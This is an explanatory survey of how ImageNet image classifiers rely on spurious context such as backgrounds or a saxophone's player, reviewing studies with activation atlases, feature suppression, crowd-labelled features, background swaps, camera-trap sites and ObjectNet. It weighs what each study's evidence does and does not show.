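A test that looks only at a classifier's final answers can miss a cue that changes its scores. Adebayo and colleagues add a cue to images that the classifier does not assign to a given class, and define the "spurious score" as how often the answer switches to that class. They call a classifier spurious if this happens more than 85% of the time. This test suits a planted tag but could miss the effect of a saxophonist. In the log-odds example, a player without a saxophone gives a saxophone probability of 0.0005, so the answer never switches, but the same player raises the probability for a visible saxophone from 0.30 to 0.91.

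### A baseball beside a whale

*Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) uses a visualisation to make a prediction and then tests it. An atlas averages similar patterns of activity from many photographs and generates an image for each average. It also estimates how much each pattern raises the score of each class. When the researchers compared "grey whale" with "great white shark", the image for one pattern that favoured the shark looked like the red stitching on a baseball. They suspected that the network used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's teeth and pink mouth.

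In one test, researchers pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale. The network's top answer changed to "great white shark" when the baseball was small and to "baseball" when it was larger.

The researchers then tried ten patches, each on 1,000 ImageNet training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the classifier's answer to the class the researchers had predicted in about two out of five images, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each image. They also compared each patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether it worked only by covering part of the original object.

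The baseball works by looking like part of a shark, so it is not context in the way a saxophonist is. A patch of noodles is a closer example. From the atlas, the researchers expected it to turn "frying pan" into "wok", and they suspected that the training photographs had more noodles in woks than in frying pans. As they also expected from the atlas, the noodles lowered the score for the original label less than the other patches they showed. The test is therefore better evidence for the method than for strong effects of context. The researchers also chose the patches by hand, used only one network, and warn that many comparisons reveal no such patches.

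The same atlas has a region of images that look like people, and some of these patterns support the class "flute". This is more direct evidence about musicians than the pictures alone because it includes an estimated effect on the class score. However, the estimate is a linear approximation, and the researchers did not report checking it by pasting a person into photographs.

### Suppressing a feature inside the network

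Researchers can also leave the photograph unchanged and remove a feature from the network's activity. Single units are often poor targets because one unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a small network meant to separate these. It rewrites a layer's activity as a longer list of features, most at or near zero, and then reconstructs the original activity from that list.

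Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied one to a classifier that recognises 70 families of aircraft. The classifier's last feature layer describes each of 49 regions of an image with 768 numbers, *x*. The autoencoder turns these into 8,192 features, *z*, and back into an approximation, *x̂*:

*z* = max(0, W₁*x* + b₁),

*x̂* = W₂*z* + b₂.

Its training minimises the average squared difference between *x* and *x̂*, plus 0.01 times the average size of the features. The second term pushes most features towards zero.

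Sharma selected eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cabin windows, and took the 50 image regions that activated each feature most. Blurring such a region and its neighbours lowered the score of the correct class by 4.5 on average and changed the classifier's answer in 22% of cases. For a random region of the same image, the figures were 1.1 and 4.5%. Some of the random regions may have contained little but sky, which would make the difference look larger.

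Suppressing the feature itself had a much smaller effect. Sharma set it to zero across the whole image, reconstructed the layer's activity, and ran the rest of the classifier. The score of the correct class fell by about 0.1, and the classifier's answer never changed. Suppressing a random feature had almost no effect on the score. Both results exclude the error from the reconstruction.

The gap suggests that the classifier spreads its evidence over several features, so removing one leaves most of it in place. The features also didn't correspond neatly to single parts, since the one for rear landing gear also responded to engines. This is a small, single-author preprint about aircraft parts, and it does not test context. But if the same test were run on the saxophone and suppressing one "player" feature barely changed the score, other features may still carry information about the player.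 A better test would simultaneously suppress all the features that respond to people, and compare the result with suppressing the same number of random features.

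## How common is learned context among ImageNet classes?

Researchers have surveyed ImageNet's 1,000 classes for learned context in two ways. In one survey, crowd workers found it in 357 classes, counting any context among the features that add most to a class score. In the other, two labellers found it in 233 classes, counting only context that seemed able to trigger the label without the object. The labellers also found it in some classes where the crowd workers had found none, including the dumbbell, so even 357 is probably too low.

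### Five units for each class

*Salient ImageNet* describes the first survey, which two researchers at the University of Maryland began with 232 classes. They used a ResNet-50, a 50-layer classifier with 2,048 units in the layer before the class scores. A unit's contribution to a class's score is its activity multiplied by a weight for that class. If a unit that responds to shoulders had an average activity of 2 and a weight of 0.5 for "saxophone" (invented numbers), it would add 1 point on average. For each class, the researchers averaged these contributions over the training photographs that the network assigned to the class, and kept the five units with the largest averages.

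Their network had learned from images with small changes chosen to mislead it, a method called adversarial training. Researchers call such a network robust. It is less accurate on ordinary photographs, but its units are easier to interpret, because changing a photograph to excite one of them produces recognisable shapes rather than the noise an ordinary network gives.

Five crowd workers judged each of the 1,160 pairs of class and unit. By majority vote, they judged 160 pairs spurious, across 93 classes. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seatbelt", they judged all five units spurious.

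The researchers had picked the 232 classes on which two networks did best and worst, rather than choosing at random. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the survey to the other 768 classes, where workers judged 12% of the units spurious, compared with 14% in the first group. The choice of classes therefore seems to have made little difference. Across all 1,000 classes, workers judged 630 of 5,000 units spurious.

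A unit may respond to one thing in five photographs and to something else in others. To check for this, workers compared heatmaps from 15 photographs for each pair. They agreed that the unit responded to the same thing in all 15 for 96% of the core features but only 87% of the spurious ones, so about one in eight spurious labels is doubtful.

Many of the spurious features are real objects that help the network recognize other classes. One unit seems to respond to mountains, which are core for "volcano" and "valley" but spurious for "marmot", "ski" and "Alpine ibex". A flower unit is core for "daisy" and spurious for "monarch butterfly". *Spuriosity Rankings*, which uses the same annotations, reports that 63.8% of the spurious features are core for some other class. A saxophone player would be an exception, because ImageNet has no class for musicians.

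### Do other networks use these features?

The workers' judgements concern a single robust network. *Salient ImageNet* tested ordinary networks by adding random noise to the part of each photograph that the heatmap marked and measuring how much accuracy fell. For "drake", an ordinary ResNet-50 was right on 95.4% of the photographs. Noise over a spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise over a core feature, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. In 34 of the 93 classes, noise over some spurious feature lowered accuracy by at least 20 points more than noise over some core feature.

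This comparison is not entirely fair, because water covers more of the picture than a head does and so receives more noise. The researchers repeated the test for some classes with stronger noise on the smaller regions, to make the total amounts similar. The drake result held, with losses of at most 16.9 points for the core features, but the "house finch" result did not. Noise over the bird initially caused a loss of only 3.1 points, compared with 24.6 for noise over the context. The stronger noise over the bird caused a loss of 60 points.

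Four ordinary networks lost about as much accuracy, averaged over classes, from noise on the context as from noise on the object, and the researchers concluded that these networks do not distinguish between the two. Singla and colleagues later measured this more carefully. They used the same photographs for both tests, widened the mask around the object, and treated everything outside it as context. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 84.5% when the noise covered the surroundings, and to 57.6% when it covered the object. All 42 networks they tested lost more accuracy from noise on the object, so the earlier conclusion was probably due in large part to the masks. But the new average includes hundreds of classes with no known spurious feature, so it is a poor guide to the worst cases.

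Noise also makes a photograph look unnatural. *Spuriosity Rankings* avoids this by sorting the photographs ImageNet already has. For each image, it takes the activity of the class's spurious units, rescales it by the average and spread for that class, and averages the results. An otter in rippling water ranks near the top of its class, and an otter on land near the bottom. The researchers then compared accuracy on the ten highest and ten lowest test photographs in each of the 357 classes.

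All 89 networks did worse on the photographs without the context, by 10 to 30 points on average. Some of that gap may have other causes, since an otter on land could also be further away or partly hidden. But the same classes tended to have large gaps across networks, with an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs. If the workers had only described quirks of one robust network, this correlation would be hard to explain, although photographs that are difficult for some other reason would also produce one.

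Context lowered accuracy in 15.7% of the classes. For "car wheel", the networks were 54.2 percentage points less accurate on photographs with a prominent car body, presumably because they chose one of the car classes. The labels explain part of this, because in the five classes where context lowered accuracy most, 80% of the photographs with the most context contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those with the least. Players could similarly lower accuracy on saxophone photographs if they were more typical of another instrument.

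Singla and colleagues also studied the robust network's mistakes by comparing photographs it wrongly assigned to a class with those it correctly assigned to that class. In 84 classes, the wrongly assigned photographs activated the spurious units more and the core units less, so context probably caused the errors. In 17 classes the pattern was reversed, and context supported the correct answers. In one "matchstick" photograph, for example, most of the stick lies outside the frame, but the flame helps identify it.

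### Context without the object

Neuhaus and colleagues set out to find harmful spurious features, which can trigger a label on their own. They also used a robust ResNet-50, but looked for groups of units that vary together. For each training photograph of a class, they listed how much each of the 2,048 units added to the class score. They then applied principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the combinations of numbers accounting for most of the variation in a list. This splits the score into

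S_c(x) = S̄_c + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …,

where S̄_c is the average score of the class's training photographs and α_l(x) is what component *l* adds for the photograph x.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of the saxophone photographs include a player. One unit adds 3 points to the score in those photographs and 1 point in the rest. Another adds 2 points when there is a player and none otherwise. The two contributions rise and fall together, so one component can represent both. Relative to the average photograph, that component adds 2 points when there is a player and subtracts 2 when there isn't.

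Splitting the score this way helps when several units respond to much the same thing. For "badger", three of the five units in the Maryland survey had the same five top photographs, which left less room to show anything else. For "hummingbird", the five units showed similar pictures and no feeder, while the five leading components of the same network included the feeder. However, the method could miss context that looks alike in every photograph of a class, because components describe differences between photographs and anything they all share becomes part of the average.

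A robust network has too many components for anyone to inspect them all. For each class, Neuhaus and colleagues took the 128 components that varied most and generated a picture for each component, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to raise α_l. They kept the ten pictures to which the network gave the highest probability of the class. A labeller marked a component as spurious only if the generated picture mainly showed something other than the object, the five top training photographs consistently showed the same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. The labelling took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours in all, and gave 337 spurious components. A second labeller removed any that the two disagreed about, which left 322.

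| | *Salient ImageNet* | Singla and colleagues | Neuhaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes examined | 232 | 1,000 (including the first 232) | 1,000 |
| Features per class | 5 units | 5 units | 10 components |
| Who decided | Majority of 5 crowd workers | Majority of 5 crowd workers | 2 labellers, who had to agree |
| Features judged spurious | 160 of 1,160 | 630 of 5,000 | 322 of about 10,000 |
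| Classes with at least one | 93 (40%) | 357 (36%) | 233 (23%) |

The criterion in the last column is stricter because the context has to appear in a picture that starts from nothing. In the Maryland survey, the exaggerated picture started from a training photograph that already showed the context, so it could look convincing even if the network would never produce the context by itself. The player in the log-odds example would count as spurious in the first survey because it raises the saxophone score, but it would probably fail the stricter test, since a player without an instrument gets a probability of only 0.0005.

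### Testing with real photographs

A generated picture can mislead, so Neuhaus and colleagues looked for real photographs that show the context without the object. They sorted the nine million images of OpenImages, another public collection, by how strongly each showed a component. For several components, they looked through the 625 highest-ranked images that the robust network assigned to the class. Of these, between 77 (for "hummingbird") and 179 (for "freight car", where the context is graffiti) did not contain the object, but all four test networks still gave them the class label.

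It can be hard to say what a component represents. The labellers called the component in the hummingbird photographs "bird feeder", but many of the images the search returned were of red flowers. It apparently represents both feeders and flowers. Feeders have parts that imitate flowers, and OpenImages has few pictures of feeders.

Flowers are also context for "bee". When the Maryland researchers explained the task to their crowd workers, they gave a flower behind a bee as an example of background. The same context can support two classes, and a network may choose the class more strongly associated with it even when the other object is visible. In two of the photographs, bees sit on a feeder, and all four networks label them "hummingbird". Jets of water appear in photographs of both fountains and fireboats, but more often in those of fireboats, so networks label many fountains as fireboats.

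The 75 photographs for each of 100 classes came from these searches and make up a dataset called Spurious ImageNet. The dataset covers one feature per class, so only 100 of the 322 features have this systematic support from real photographs. Neuhaus and colleagues kept only photographs that some of the networks had already mislabelled, so the share of wrong answers in the dataset is not a natural error rate. In small sets collected without such filtering, which are a better guide to that rate, the robust network labelled eight out of ten canal scenes without gondolas "gondola" and seven out of ten American flags without poles "flagpole".

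To compare networks, Neuhaus and colleagues calculated an AUC for each class. This is the chance that a randomly chosen test photograph of the object gets a higher probability for the class than a randomly chosen photograph of the context alone. A network that ignored the context should score 1, and one that could not separate the two groups would score 0.5.

| Network | Training images | Average AUC over 100 classes |
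|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 used to find the features | ImageNet | 0.630 |
| Robust ResNet-50 from the Maryland survey | ImageNet | 0.651 |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 0.748 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 0.851 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet | 0.882 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then ImageNet | 0.917 |

No ordinary network trained only on ImageNet scored above 0.882. The last network in the table was first trained on ImageNet-21k, a larger version with many more classes. Some things that are context in ImageNet, such as flags and bird feeders, have their own labels in ImageNet-21k, which may explain why training on it first helps. A label for the player might also help with the saxophone, but nobody has tested this.

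A network can have a high AUC for a class and still mislabel most photographs that show only its context. One network with an AUC of 0.93 for "quill" labelled more than 70% of the handwriting photographs "quill", though none of them contained one. The AUC depends only on how the photographs rank by probability. If, hypothetically, every photograph of a quill got a probability of 0.9 and every photograph of handwriting got 0.6, the AUC would be a perfect 1, but the network would still label all the handwriting "quill".

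The class most similar to the saxophone may be "puck", where the context is ice hockey players and part of the rink's boundary. The network gave this label to all 75 photographs without a puck. Neuhaus and colleagues conclude that the network never learned the puck itself, because pucks are tiny or invisible in the training photographs. The evidence doesn't establish this, since a network that responds to hockey players could also respond to a puck in close-up. A photograph of a puck on a table would test this.

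The two groups disagree about transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches and relates them to one another. Singla and colleagues found that transformers depend more on context than older convolutional networks, such as the ResNets, do. Neuhaus and colleagues found no clear difference, and in their test the transformer ViT-B scored almost the same as ResNet-50.

Singla and colleagues' measure may account for this. They took the accuracy with noise on the surroundings, subtracted the accuracy with noise on the object, and divided by the largest difference possible for a network with the same average accuracy under noise. With accuracies in percent, ResNet-50 scored (84.5 − 57.6) / 57.9 = 0.46, and DeiT-B, a transformer, scored (94.6 − 91.6) / 13.8 = 0.22. But DeiT-B recognised most objects under the noise, so its low score may reflect tolerance of noise more than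 use of context. Testing on the photographs without objects avoids this problem.

### Adding context to a photograph

Another test starts with a real photograph and changes it until the classifier gives a different answer. The result is a visual counterfactual, a picture of what would have to be different for the image to get another label. Neuhaus and colleagues made theirs with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. They steered every step in the direction

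0.1 *g*_class − 0.35 *g*_distance + 0.05 *g*_component.

Here the direction *g*_class raises the classifier's confidence in the new class, *g*_distance takes the image further from the original, and *g*_component strengthens a chosen spurious component. All three have the same length before weighting. The minus sign keeps the image close to the original photograph. The classifier had never seen noisy images in training, so at each step it received an estimate of the finished picture.

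In the published examples, small, realistic changes to a photograph made the robust network switch to a new answer with high confidence. Adding graffiti, but no part of a freight car, produced the answer "freight car", and adding a jet of water produced "fireboat". A flag without a pole produced "flagpole", and a printed label produced "hard disc".

These pictures are better evidence than an ordinary class visualisation, because most of the scene stays as it was and only the context is new. The third term makes the software add that context, so its appearance is not an independent finding. The evidence is that the classifier's answer changes while the object is still missing. Neuhaus and colleagues show this for a few chosen examples and one network, without a control edit of the same size. For the saxophone, the same method could add a player to an empty stage, and adding a dancer would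 be a reasonable control.

### Saxophones, steel drums and dumbbells

Neither count shows whether classifiers learn context for the saxophone. Neuhaus and colleagues name only some of their 233 classes in the text, and the saxophone is not among those named, though it could still be one of the 233. The Maryland group put all 5,000 of its pairs on a website, where anyone can look up the saxophone's five units and see whether workers judged any of them spurious.

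Two other instruments, the steel drum and the ocarina (a small wind instrument), are among the 100 classes of Spurious ImageNet. As with the dumbbell, this shows that some context triggers the label, but it doesn't identify that context. A player is an obvious candidate for the steel drum, because its training photographs contain so many faces.

Both instruments and the dumbbell are among 46 classes in Spurious ImageNet for which Neuhaus and colleagues found no spurious feature in the Maryland survey. Adding those 46 to the 357 gives at least 403 classes in which at least one of the two groups found learned context. Even if all five of the saxophone's units turned out to be core, that would be weak evidence that networks ignore the player, because the same survey missed the dumbbell, the best-known example of learned context.

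### What the counts depend on

Five units per class are probably too few. In the first 232 classes, workers found more spurious features among the fourth and fifth units than among the first three, so a longer list would very likely have found more. Using ten components gave more candidates than using five units, but labellers saw a component only if it also produced a picture with a high probability of the class.

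The choice of network could have raised or lowered the counts. Both surveys used robust networks, which seem to depend more on context than ordinary ones. Adversarial training lowered the average score of ResNets on Singla and colleagues' measure from 0.44 to 0.38, and the two robust networks have by far the lowest AUCs in the table. Some of the features may therefore matter less in the classifiers people use. But an ordinary network could also rely on context that a robust one does not, and neither survey would find it. *Spuriosity Rankings* acknowledges that its annotations cover only some of the spurious features.

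The counts also depend on what people think belongs to an object. In an early trial, the Maryland researchers defined a spurious feature as one that could be removed without changing the label. Workers then marked a dog's limbs as spurious, because a dog without visible limbs is still a dog. The researchers switched to asking whether the feature is part of the object, which solved the problem for dogs but not for every class. A flame is not part of a matchstick, yet few people would call it a mistake to recognise a lit match by its flame. Fingers on a saxophone's keys are a similar borderline case.

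*Spuriosity Rankings* describes two ways software could take over some of this work. It could automate the step in which people interpret a unit, or a model that connects text with images could turn a written description into a detector. A researcher could then type "a person playing an instrument" and sort every photograph of a saxophone by how well it fits. Checking all of the instrument classes for a player would take little effort, but somebody would first have to think of looking for one, and then decide whether a player is part of the class.

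## How much accuracy is lost when the context changes?

ImageNet classifiers lost 6 to 14 percentage points of accuracy when researchers replaced an object's usual kind of background with a random one. In other tests, accuracy fell by 22 points for animals at new camera sites and by 40 to 45 points for household objects in unusual places and poses, but lighting, viewpoint and object size explain part of those losses. An ordinary test set reveals little of the loss from changed context, because its photographs tend to have the same context as the training photographs.

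### What an ordinary test set measures

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier recognises 95% of saxophones photographed with a player and 60% of those photographed without one. If 80% of the test photographs include a player, its accuracy is

0.80 × 95% + 0.20 × 60% = 88%.

In a shop catalogue where only 5% of the saxophones have a player, it is

0.05 × 95% + 0.95 × 60% ≈ 62%.

The classifier is the same in both cases. Only the mix of photographs has changed.

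A second classifier that recognises 85% of saxophones, whether or not someone is playing them, would score 3 points lower than the first on the ordinary test and 23 points higher on the catalogue. Choosing between them by ordinary test accuracy would therefore give the shop the worse classifier for its catalogue.

Measuring accuracy separately for played and unplayed saxophones would reveal the problem, but someone would first have to label which photographs include a player. There would also be few photographs of unplayed saxophones. ImageNet's usual test set has 50,000 images, or 50 per class. If 80% of the saxophone photographs included a player, only ten would show an unplayed saxophone, and one photograph would change the accuracy for that group by 10 points.

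### Swapped backgrounds

To isolate the effect of the background, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto backgrounds from other photographs (*Noise or Signal*, 2020). Their dataset, ImageNet-9, groups ImageNet classes into nine broad classes, such as dog, insect and instrument, with 450 test images each. One version gives each object a background from its own broad class, while another uses a background from a class chosen at random. Both versions involve the same cutting and pasting, so the difference in accuracy between them should be due to the kind of background.

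The table compares two ResNet-50 models. One was trained on all of ImageNet, and the other was trained to recognize only the nine broad classes, using the ImageNet photographs that belong to them.

| Training images | Original photographs | Background from the same class | Background from a random class | Loss due to the kind of background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 points |
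| Nine broad classes only | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 points |

The ImageNet network scored 13.9 points lower on backgrounds from the same class than on the original photographs, and 19.9 points lower on random backgrounds. The 13.9-point loss may come from rough edges left by the editing, or from the loss of details in the original scene. Only the remaining 6.0 points are clearly due to the kind of background. The gap between same-class and random backgrounds ranged from 6 to 14 points across five ImageNet networks and from 13 to 22 across five networks trained on the nine classes.

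The two copies of ResNet-50 are almost equally accurate on the original photographs, although one depends on the background more than twice as much as the other. Xiao and colleagues tried to find out why. Training on more detailed classes reduced the loss of accuracy slightly, and training on more images hardly reduced it at all, so they left the question open.

Two of their figures are easy to misread. For 87.5% of the objects, they found at least one background that made a network answer with the background's class. They tried many backgrounds for each object and counted the most harmful one, so this is not an error rate for ordinary photographs. They also report that networks needed the background for about 35% of the images, meaning that a network classified the original photograph correctly but got the object wrong on a random background. That 35% includes objects the network missed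 because of the cutting and pasting.

ImageNet-9 could easily understate the effect for saxophones. A network that classifies a saxophone as a trombone is still scored as correct, because ImageNet-9 puts both in its musical instrument class. The cut-out saxophone may also include the player's fingers, in which case changing the background removes only part of the context.

A more recent experiment varies how unsuitable the background is. Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds, after using software to remove the original objects and fill the holes. To measure how far an object's class is from the background's original class, they used the weights in a classifier's last layer, where each class *i* has a list of weights *u*ᵢ. The distance between two classes is

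D_ij = 1 − (*u*ᵢ · *u*ⱼ) / (‖*u*ᵢ‖ ‖*u*ⱼ‖),

which is small when the classifier looks for similar features in both. The researchers put the distances from ten classifiers on a common scale and averaged them.

All 35 networks tested, including some trained on pairs of images and text, became less accurate as the backgrounds grew more distant. Accuracy fell by about 9 to 19 points between the closest backgrounds and the most distant. The dependence on background that Xiao and colleagues measured in 2020 therefore also appears in a wider range of networks. But the 35 include older designs such as ResNet-50, so the 9-to-19-point range does not describe only the best classifiers of 2026.

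Most of the decline came from natural scenes. In scenes related to people, accuracy more often rose with distance, perhaps because such scenes look less alike and create weaker expectations. A saxophone's usual surroundings belong to this group, so the average decline may be a poor guide to how accuracy changes when somebody moves one from a stage to a kitchen. The result also depends on how distance is measured, since distances taken from WordNet gave a different curve.

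Bersch and colleagues looked at what one transformer had detected in each patch of the image. In some errors, many patches still indicated the correct object, but this evidence did not carry through to the network's answer. As the distance grew, however, most of the additional errors were cases where few patches indicated the correct object.

### Animals at new camera sites

Camera traps let researchers change the background without editing photographs. Heat or movement triggers these fixed cameras, so the scene at each site hardly changes and no photographer chooses the framing. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 photographs from 20 sites in the American Southwest. They trained Inception-v3, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, to recognise 15 kinds of animal using photographs from ten of the sites. They then tested it on photographs taken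 on other days at those sites and on photographs from nine new sites.

The classifier got 19.1% of the images wrong at familiar sites and 41.0% at new ones. When the researchers trained and tested it on crops that contained just the animal, the error rates were 8.1% and 19.6%.

Cropping reduced the gap between familiar and new sites from 22.0 points to 11.4, so the surroundings may account for about half of it. This estimate is rough because a crop also enlarges the animal, which helps with distant ones, and still contains some of the scenery. Beery and colleagues emphasise the ratio of the error rates, and by that measure cropping made the problem slightly worse. The error rate at new sites was 2.15 times the rate at familiar sites with full images and 2.40 times with crops.

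Many of the photographs are hard to classify for other reasons, including poor light, motion blur, camouflage, animals that are small or very close, and bushes in the way. These problems occur at familiar sites too, so they explain the high error rates better than they explain the gap between familiar and new sites. But the sites also differ in camera type and lighting, which could explain part of the gap that remains after cropping.

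The overall mix of species was similar in the two test sets, so it probably does not explain the gap. But each site had its own mix. If one site produced mostly bobcats, a network could learn to associate a particular rock with "bobcat", just as it could learn to associate a player with "saxophone", but the rock would help only at that site.

More photographs of the same sites improved accuracy only slightly. In a separate set of runs with crops, accuracy at new sites was 80.6% with a quarter of the training images, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Increasing the number of training sites from two to ten also made little difference, although Beery and colleagues expected the gap to narrow with many more sites.

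In the same work, Beery and colleagues gave three photographs of cows to a commercial image-labelling service. It labelled the one in a pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the five most confident labels included "water" and "seashore" but no animal. For the third photograph, also by the sea, the top five included "mammal" but not "cow". Three pictures chosen to make a point are weak evidence, and the top five labels do not show how close "cow" was to making the list.

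Researchers still use these camera-trap photographs as a test. *WildIng* (2026), which presents a method for recognising animals across different regions, uses them together with photographs from the African savanna.

### Household objects in unusual places and poses

The largest of these losses, on *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019), is also the hardest to divide among its causes. Thousands of crowd workers photographed objects in their own homes. For each photograph, an app randomly assigned one of four rooms, three camera angles and 50 object rotations, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. The test set has 50,000 photographs of 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's.

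On the shared classes, six ImageNet networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than they did on ImageNet. One of them, ResNet-152, recognised 29% of the objects, while people recognised about 95% in a preliminary test.

To find out which changes mattered, Barbu and colleagues ranked the four rooms by accuracy for each class and averaged the results over classes. ResNet-152 was about 15 points more accurate in the best room than in the worst. The same calculation gave a gap of about 20 points for rotation and 15 for camera angle. The researchers concluded that these three factors together account for much of the loss.

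The figure for rooms is less informative than it looks, because ranking rooms by accuracy creates a gap between the best and worst even when the room has no effect. The shared classes have about 164 photographs each, or about 41 per room if they divide evenly. If the network had a 29% chance of recognising an object in any room, random variation alone would put the best room about 15 percentage points above the worst on average. The gap expected from chance is somewhat smaller because the classes differ in difficulty, but it could still explain most of the reported effect. Barbu and colleagues also found that accuracy mostly recovers when only the best-performing conditions are kept, and the same objection applies to that result.

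Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, blamed clutter for part of the loss. He argued that ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, while ObjectNet photographs often show several. He drew a box around the target object in each of the 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported, and 20 to 30 points higher than in his own tests on the full photographs, where his results had been lower than theirs. For bananas, accuracy rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

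Cropping to a box removes the room and the other objects and makes the target larger, so the improvement is an estimate of all three effects together. Barbu and colleagues also describe their photographs as mostly uncluttered, with the object near the centre, which does not fit well with Borji's explanation.

Even with the boxes, the networks did much worse than on ImageNet. Unusual rotations and camera angles are likely causes of the remaining loss, but some of it may not come from the deliberate changes in room, rotation or camera angle. Borji mentions an earlier project that collected a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure as closely as possible. The best networks still scored about 11 points lower on it than on the original test set.

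### When only the context is there

These tests count how often a network fails to recognize an object, not how often context alone makes it report one that isn't there. In ImageNet-9, a single answer can be both errors. If a network labels a dog "insect" when the dog appears on a background from an insect photo, it has missed the dog and reported an insect that isn't there.

*Hard ImageNet* (Moayeri, Singla and Feizi, 2022) tested for false alarms by removing objects from photographs. It used the 15 ImageNet classes for which crowd workers in the Maryland survey had judged all five units spurious. Many are things people use or wear, such as skis, snorkels, sunglasses and the balance beam. The saxophone is not among them, so at least one of its five units was not judged spurious.

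The researchers removed the object by painting it grey, painting the whole box around it grey, or covering the box with a neighbouring piece of the photograph. With each method, DeiT, a transformer trained on ImageNet, still predicted the missing object's class more than half of the time, from 1,000 options.

Moayeri and colleagues then retrained the last layer of two networks to choose among only the 15 classes:

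| Network | Full photograph | Object painted grey | Box painted grey | Box covered with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

The last two columns are better evidence because a grey object still has a recognisable outline. The task is also much easier with only 15 classes. Few answers besides "ski" are plausible for a snowy slope with a skier, and the network cannot answer that the skis are missing.

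Covering the object lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by 27 points, so the table does not support the suggestion by Moayeri and colleagues that the networks may not have learned to detect these objects at all. The unnatural edit may account for some of that loss, but if the network ignored the object, the edit would have to account for all of it, which seems unlikely.

Object size complicates the comparison with other classes, because the objects in Hard ImageNet are smaller and further from the centre than those in the dataset Moayeri and colleagues compared it with. The standard crop before testing sometimes removes the object completely, leaving the network only the context. Small objects also often appear in large, easily recognised surroundings, so it is unclear whether the size of the object or the surroundings lead a network to rely on context.

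*Corner Cases* (2025) reports a similar pattern across ImageNet. The dataset's photographs tend to show large, centred objects, and the strength of the spurious cues in the background is related to the object's size and position. The paper introduces a version of ImageNet called Hard-Spurious-ImageNet to study these effects. For the saxophone, a fair test would keep the instrument the same size with and without its player. Otherwise, a low score for a small saxophone in a shop window could be due to its size rather than the missing player.

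### Why a false alarm can be confident

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its answer, and that probability depends on how far the class leads the other classes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a photograph of a saxophone and its player scores 14 for "saxophone", 8 for each of three other instruments and 0 for the remaining 996 classes. The softmax function gives "saxophone" a probability of

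e¹⁴ / (e¹⁴ + 3e⁸ + 996) ≈ 0.99.

If somebody removes the instrument and all four instrument scores fall by 5, the probability is

e⁹ / (e⁹ + 3e³ + 996) ≈ 0.88.

The saxophone score has fallen far, but no other class has risen to replace it. An ImageNet classifier has no "none of these" class, so the probabilities must still add up to 1 across the classes it does have. The classifier in the earlier log-odds example didn't have this problem because "not a saxophone" was one of its possible outputs.

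Training does little to correct this, because it only pushes probabilities towards the frequencies in the training photographs. If nearly every training photograph of a musician with hands raised in a certain way is labelled "saxophone", a high probability for that label is justified on those photographs, but it may not be justified on photographs in which the musician is holding something else, or nothing.

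*ODP-Bench* (2025) compares confidence with accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-R (drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet objects), and a set of microscope images. Confidence and accuracy matched much less closely on the last two. Neither was designed to test false alarms from context, so this is evidence about out-of-distribution inputs in general.

A classifier can also be confident when it misses an object. At one new camera site, Beery and colleagues' classifier labelled a bobcat "cat" in three consecutive frames, with an average confidence of 0.82. Accepting only confident answers would therefore not reliably remove either kind of error.

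### Does higher ordinary accuracy carry over?

If classifiers that do better on ordinary test images also did better when the context changes, people could choose a classifier by its ImageNet score. The best evidence that they do comes from Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). *Accuracy on the Line* covers more than 3,000 trained models, from simple statistical methods to deep networks, and compares each model's accuracy on ordinary images with its accuracy on images from a different source.

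They used the probit scale, which stretches the differences near 0% and 100%. It replaces an accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, and 97.7% becomes 2. On this scale, the models often lay close to a straight line,

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = *a* Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + *b*,

where Φ⁻¹ stands for the conversion, *a* is the slope and *b* is the intercept. With invented values of *a* = 1 and *b* = −0.875, a classifier with 88% ordinary accuracy would score about 62% on the new images, and one with 95% would score about 78%. The better classifier does better on both tests, and its loss is smaller, but it still loses 17 points.

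A straight line relating accuracy on the original ImageNet test set to accuracy on the newly collected one accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models. But the collectors had tried to reproduce the original photographs, so the context probably changed little. Photographs from new camera-trap sites are a better test of a change in context. For these, a line accounted for 88.1% of the variation among networks that had first learned from ImageNet, and only 53.6% among those trained from scratch. A line did not fit the results for tissue samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on samples from the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on samples from the new one.

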